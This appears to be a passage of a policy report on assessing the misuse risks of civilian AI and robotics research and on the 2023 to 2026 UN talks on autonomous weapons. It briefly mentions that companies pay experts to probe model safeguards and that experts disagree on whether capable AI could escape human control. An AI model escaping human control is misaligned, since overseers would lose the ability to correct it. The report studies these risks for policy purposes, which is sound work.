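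A university group might, for example, want to put its program for controlling a swarm of drones online for anyone to use. It would first ask what could go wrong, how likely that is and what the consequences would be. The obvious danger is that an army or an armed group adapts the program for attacks. The likelihood depends largely on how finished the program is. Anyone with some technical skill can reuse tested, documented code, but someone working from a theoretical paper would still have to do most of the work. The group would also consider who would be harmed, over how wide an area, and whether the harm would recur.

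The group then scores the risk. Righetti and Boulanin suggest a simple grid that rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two ratings. Finished swarm software might rate 3 on both, for a score of 9, which calls for drastic measures or no release at all. A theoretical paper on the same idea might also rate 3 for severity but only 1 for likelihood. Its score of 3 is on the border between low and medium risk, where basic precautions may be enough.

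These scores look more exact than they are. Nobody knows the true likelihood of misuse, and researchers who want to publish have a reason to guess low. Righetti and Boulanin accept that the judgement is partly subjective. They recommend involving people with different interests, also weighing the benefits of publication, and explaining the decision openly.

The group can then accept the risk, avoid it by not publishing, reduce it, or alert others, such as a government, who are better placed to act. There are many ways to reduce it between full publication and secrecy:

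- During the research, the group can consult the university's ethics board and check that its partners will protect sensitive details. It can also build in geofencing, which stops a drone from entering chosen areas.
- At publication, it can leave out the most sensitive details, release a version with fewer functions, or release the parts gradually while watching for misuse. It can also give the full code only to researchers who identify themselves and accept conditions.
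- After release, a group or company that still controls the product can monitor its use and withdraw licences or updates from people who break the terms.

Measures taken after release work best for products that stay connected to their maker. Boston Dynamics, for instance, developed ways to detect when someone has armed one of its robot dogs. A university group cannot control code that strangers have already copied, so it loses most of its influence when it publishes. Righetti and Boulanin still oppose closing research indiscriminately, because open code lets others check results and makes the field easier to enter.

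The method is weakest on who counts as irresponsible. Ukrainian manufacturers have built attack drones with Betaflight, a free flight-control program, and many Europeans regard that as legitimate self-defence. Righetti and Boulanin note that military use is not necessarily misuse. A licence that bans all military use would forbid Ukraine's too, but a university group that wants to allow some armies has to choose which ones. According to SIPRI, European governments have become less worried about the military use of civilian technology since Russia's invasion. The European Commission has proposed opening its next research programme, due to start in 2028, to projects with both civilian and military uses.

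### SIPRI's findings on companies and universities

In November 2025, SIPRI published a study of civilian AI by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink. It drew on existing research and on the project's events between 2022 and 2025, where more than 200 experts from universities, companies, governments and international organisations shared their views. In one exercise, experts rated their concern about misuse from 0 to 5. They generally considered political misuse, such as faked recordings, the most pressing risk, and most thought generative AI had changed cyberattacks more than physical ones. They disagreed far more about accidental and structural risks, especially whether very capable AI systems might escape human control.

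Small firms told the organisers that misuse was rarely among their top priorities. They had no staff to study it and wanted short checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers. The largest companies have specialists for this, test what their models know about weapons or hacking, and pay experts to try to get around the safeguards. They said these measures had helped them detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse, but outsiders have trouble checking this because the companies publish few technical details. Company representatives replied that a detailed account would help attackers. The companies' commitment has also varied. SIPRI notes that competition led several to release products faster, and that some loosened restrictions in 2025 after the change of government in the United States.

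The main difficulty in universities is that promotion depends on publications, and academics earn little credit for delaying a paper or leaving something out of it. Many large universities have a board that can advise on misuse, but researchers usually have to approach it themselves, and junior researchers often do not know that they can or must.

The paper concludes from this that developers cannot manage the risks on their own. Everyone would benefit if all companies were careful, but a company that delays a product for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Governments therefore need to set minimum standards and coordinate them internationally. Large companies generally prefer voluntary commitments and light national rules, and doubt that a UN body could keep up with the technology. Many academics and civil society groups want regulation with clear enforcement, to keep companies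 from rushing to release products without adequate safety checks.

The study is useful evidence of what developers think and the obstacles they face. It is weaker as a survey, because the people who attended these events were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. It recommends responsible innovation, which SIPRI maintains could prevent or reduce most of the risks, but does not test this by comparing teams that used the method with teams that did not. SIPRI's claim is plausible for the misuse of a particular product, and much less so for structural risks. An engineer can restrict access to a drone program but can do little about rivalry between the United States and China.

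This conclusion is in some tension with the project. If competition and academic promotion are the main obstacles, training sixty students will not remove them. The better argument for the training, which the paper also makes, is that new rules would need engineers able to carry them out.

### Evidence of results

In its accounts of the project, UNODA reports attendance, nationalities and topics, but not whether participants later changed their research or universities adopted the teaching material. The Council of the European Union was to evaluate the project from quarterly reports by UNODA and SIPRI. Those reports could show that the work took place on time and within budget, but changes in research practice would take longer to appear.

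SIPRI names four universities that have made some effort to teach responsible innovation: New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn University of Technology. Three of them helped to run the project's events, but UNODA and SIPRI probably chose them because they were already interested in the subject, so their teaching is weak evidence of the project's influence. A better test would compare course outlines from before and after the project, or follow both the students who attended and the applicants who were not selected.

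The EU decision behind the project expired by mid-May 2026 at the latest, unless EU governments extended it. It was to run for three years after the European Commission and UNODA signed a funding agreement, and would have lapsed if they had not signed within six months. UNODA's project news ends in August 2025 with the handbook and mentions no second phase. Teachers can still use the handbook and the slides and reading lists in UNODA's *Responsible AI and peace and security*, but without a new grant UNODA would have little money to update them or find out who uses them.

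## The draft text and the Review Conference, 2023 to November 2026

By 2022 delegations had begun to write competing versions of new rules, while still arguing about whether to have any. The United States, Britain, Japan and a few allies submitted a list of principles and good practices that year, and in 2023 reworked it into "draft articles". These applied existing prohibitions in humanitarian law, such as the ban on attacking civilians, to autonomous weapons. By 2025 the draft had eleven sponsors, including Poland, South Korea and the Baltic states, according to *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list kept by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will.

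A mostly Latin American group, joined by the Philippines, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and others, submitted a draft for a sixth CCW protocol in 2023. The draft would have banned autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control, even when a particular use was legal under existing law. France, Germany and several other European countries took a middle position and wanted to ban weapons wholly outside human control and regulate the rest. All these proposals relied on humanitarian law and gave humans some role, but they differed over whether the rules would be binding and whether they would go beyond existing law.

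In November 2023 CCW states asked the expert group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature". The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the mandate a "carefully crafted formula". It was compatible with every draft, so the United States could help write the text without conceding that it would become law, while Austria could hope that it would.

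In den Bosch produced successive versions of the rolling text over the next three years. He wrote the first in 2024, drawing on that year's opening session, written replies to his questions and three online consultations. He presented it on the understanding that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", as the United Nations recorded in his summary. A delegation could accept a paragraph provisionally and still reject the whole text.

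### The rolling text, box by box

The expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), has five sections, which delegates called boxes.

Box I defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still covers a weapon if an operator set the target parameters beforehand, or if it can be used without killing anyone. States may later exclude certain types of system.

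Box II applies humanitarian law to the development and use of autonomous weapons, both in wars between states and in civil wars. The duties fall on states, warring parties and individuals, not on machines. Where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants are still protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", a formula dating from 1899.

Box III contains the prohibitions, most of which restate existing law. Nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully, and nobody may direct one at civilians. The most useful one covers weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It turns the general ban on indiscriminate attacks into a practical test for a commander with a machine-learning system.

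The same box requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve it. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and should be able to deactivate the weapon in time. They should also prevent the software from significantly changing its own mission. For example, a commander might send a munition to search for radars for two hours inside a marked area, allow it one strike, and lock its software before launch. The list uses "should" throughout, so these measures could remain recommendations even in a binding protocol.

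Box IV covers the period before deployment. States should review whether a new weapon is lawful, and review it again after any change that significantly affects how it chooses targets. They should test it in realistic simulations and train its operators. They should also reduce automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and unintended bias, including bias in data sets. A classifier trained on pictures of one army's trucks might mistake farm vehicles elsewhere for targets, and an operator with automation bias would be less likely to notice the error. States may exchange information about their legal reviews but do not have to.

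Box V keeps responsibility with humans, and some of its wording is firmer. It says states "must" ensure individual accountability, suppress violations and have internal procedures for investigating incidents. States should also give operators understandable interfaces, but no outside body would check whether states do any of these things.

The resulting text was close enough to the rival drafts for both camps to work with. According to a United Nations transcript, one co-sponsor of the draft protocol told the group that the two texts converged on human control, weapons reviews, responsibility and certain prohibitions.

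### How the definition and the safeguards changed

The clearest changes were to the definition. In November 2024 the draft covered an "integrated combination" of weapons and technology that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. Article 36 (2025), a British organisation that campaigns for a treaty, worried that "integrated" might cover only weapons with all their functions in one physical unit. By June 2026 the chair's draft referred to "functionally integrated technological components". The final report of September 2026 removed the reference to integration and defined the weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".

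In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. The legal scholar Aurel Sari disagrees in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Functional integration covered only parts that a weapon needs to work, so it left out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Parts that merely operate together could include a changing network in which one sensor spots a vehicle, a distant computer confirms it as a target and the nearest launcher fires. On this reading, the final wording is broader, and states might have to review sensors and software that are not themselves weapons. The final wording also answers the worry that Article 36 had raised.

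Other changes narrowed the definition. The 2024 draft required a weapon to engage a target and either identify or select it, while the final version requires all three. The weapon must also be capable of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life". The group excluded cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. This exclusion would cover a missile fired at a chosen ship but should not cover a drone sent to attack any tank it finds, though states may argue about how specific a target has to be.

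The provisions on bias remained and now mention bias in AI models as well as in data. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that some participants at a consultation in January 2026 complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had been dropped. The July draft of the final report restored it and added explainability. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation supported qualifying these terms with a word such as "adequately" on 2 September, arguing that a weapon should be predictable enough for human judgement and lawful use. That is reasonable, since no image classifier is perfectly predictable, but it would let each army decide what was adequate.

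The wording on human control also shifted. According to the United Nations transcript, Greece said at the same session that it preferred the original phrase but could accept "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercised the control. The final elements still call for a responsible human chain of command and limits on targets, time and area, but they call for the ability to deactivate a weapon only where feasible. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in the Korean magazine 한겨레21, described the outcome as the removal of safeguards after three years of talks.

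By July, the draft text already lacked two protections that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered essential. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because such weapons may fail to recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. It also asked them to restore a limit from earlier drafts that confined attacks to objects that are military by nature. That limit would allow attacks on a tank, which is always a military target, but not on a civilian bus, which may be carrying passengers a few hours after it carried troops.

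Even so, the ICRC called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. It was less positive about the final version. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said in a paper for the Review Conference that the group had failed to agree on the substance of prohibitions and restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the report, but still considered it good enough to start negotiations. It counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties.

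The expert group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) presented it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Accepting the report did not commit Russia or the United States to such talks.

### What UNODA and UNIDIR did around the sessions

UNODA's page for the 2026 sessions lists two versions of the rolling text, two drafts of the final report, the chair's additional suggestions and five working papers. The CCW's support unit, part of UNODA, told delegations how to attend and linked to recordings of the public meetings. The second draft of the report came out on 3 September, one day before adoption. No formal meeting took place on the last morning, probably because delegations were still negotiating. At the opening of the final session, the secretariat played a video message in which Nakamitsu thanked in den Bosch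 for his leadership, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026).

UNODA's page also advertised events held alongside the talks. In March SIPRI and Canada's defence department invited delegates to a briefing on how armies can write requirements for human control into purchasing contracts. Stop Killer Robots organised discussions on next steps for states and, in September, on investors.

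UNIDIR presented a field manual on humanitarian law in March and ran four workshops before the morning meetings from 31 August to 3 September. In each workshop, delegates considered different realistic scenarios of autonomous weapons used in wars between states and in civil wars, with questions about whether the use would be lawful. The workshops were open to all delegates, first come, first served. Scenarios let diplomats discuss an attack of doubtful legality without committing their governments to particular wording, which is difficult in the formal sessions. UNIDIR could offer this help more freely than UNODA because it does not run the negotiations.

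### The Seventh Review Conference

Delegations arrived in Geneva on 16 November with different plans for the expert group. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who chaired the committee responsible for the new mandate, had proposed in October that states negotiate a protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft within a year, and Stop Killer Robots supported that timetable. The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding text. The figures in the table come from 日本時事新聞 and Løvold.

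| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and six others | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, and states never adopted it or the rules of procedure. The final document names no objector and gives no reason, but the dispute was probably about observers again. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reported that in November 2024 Russia had agreed to confirm the rules only if states restricted observers' participation. That annual meeting went ahead informally. In 2026 the deadlock moved the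 talks off camera and prevented a formal review of how the convention and its protocols were working.

Support for a treaty was nevertheless broad. Early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By mid-conference, Stop Killer Robots' count of states supporting a treaty had reached 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

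The fullest account of how the wording changed comes from a supporter of a treaty, Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so no public record confirms each step. In Løvold's account, Schialer's mandate to negotiate a protocol changed as follows:

- **Thursday evening:** Square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded all the main provisions. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
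- **Friday afternoon:** A new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
- **Friday night:** This became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol. The next version dropped the presumption.
- **About 2:00 on Saturday:** The draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", with prohibitions and restrictions.
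- **By 3:30:** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The adopted document matches the end of this account, according to 日本時事新聞's summary of the version UNODA posted. The group is to write an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out, and to consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. The document contains no mandate to "negotiate". The group's report, which it will adopt by consensus, must recommend the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

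The group will next meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the annual meeting of CCW states that November, and the full report is due at the 2028 meeting. States estimated the cost of ten meeting days at $348,700 and added one full-time post to the support unit.

### Progress or a lost opportunity

The new mandate gives the group two years to write an instrument. Under the previous mandate, from 2023 to 2026, it had three years to collect elements for a possible one. The group must now also make a recommendation on a binding protocol, a question the previous mandate left open. The conference endorsed the September elements, which makes it harder to start over.

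Critics focused more on what the majority gave up. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, though it considered the large majority in favour of negotiations a strong signal. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it an "empty agreement".

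The change of verb probably matters less than the other losses. Delegates who spend ten days a year drafting an instrument by consensus will do much the same work whether they call it elaboration or negotiation. But the mandate no longer requires them to include prohibitions, and it carries no presumption that the result will be binding. A government that wants guidelines can now take part in good faith and still oppose a treaty at the end.

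The United States gave its reasons in a working paper of 4 November. It argued that states could revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also repeated its argument that autonomy can spare civilians, and said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The flexibility argument is reasonable for technical guidance on testing or data, but weaker for a rule against targeting people, which should not need revision as technology changes.

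Russia's reasons are harder to establish. According to Løvold, delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That may have been true, or a way to refuse without defending a position.

Before the conference, Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) warned against treating a ban as the only measure of success, since states might agree on more than the public argument suggested. The September report partly supports this view. States agreed on a definition and a list of safeguards, which had seemed unlikely in 2022. But almost all the overnight concessions went in the same direction, and states genuinely disagreed over binding rules.

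### Consensus or another forum

Japan is among the serious defenders of consensus. It told the UN in 2024 that rules would be effective in a harsh security environment only if states agreed on them, and that states with advanced technology had to take part. Its position has a practical basis, because if it joined a treaty without Russia, North Korea and China, it would accept limits that its armed neighbours did not. Russia and North Korea voted against the October 2026 resolution calling for negotiations, and China abstained. Another argument for consensus is that Russia and the United States accepted the September elements, so they cannot easily dismiss them as the work of their opponents.

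The consensus rule causes delay. CCW states last adopted a protocol in 2003, and Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, saw great-power vetoes as the obstacle even as momentum for regulation grew. Belgium warned before the conference that failure to agree a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the convention. The dispute over the agenda was a further embarrassment because it stopped states from formally carrying out the review they had come to Geneva to do. Allowing votes on agendas and observers while keeping consensus for weapons rules would remove some of these obstacles, but it would not have prevented the removal of the word "negotiate".

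Several campaigners now want to move the issue out of the expert group. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for this, and Løvold reached the same conclusion. Talks in the General Assembly or among a smaller group of governments could produce the bans on unpredictable and anti-personnel weapons that the expert group left out.

Campaigners would have to find out how many governments were willing to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. The October resolution, which 163 states voted for, asked the CCW to advance to negotiations and did not propose replacing it. Some of those states, particularly allies of the United States, may prefer to wait for the group's recommendation in 2028. A treaty outside the CCW could still put political pressure on states that refused to join.
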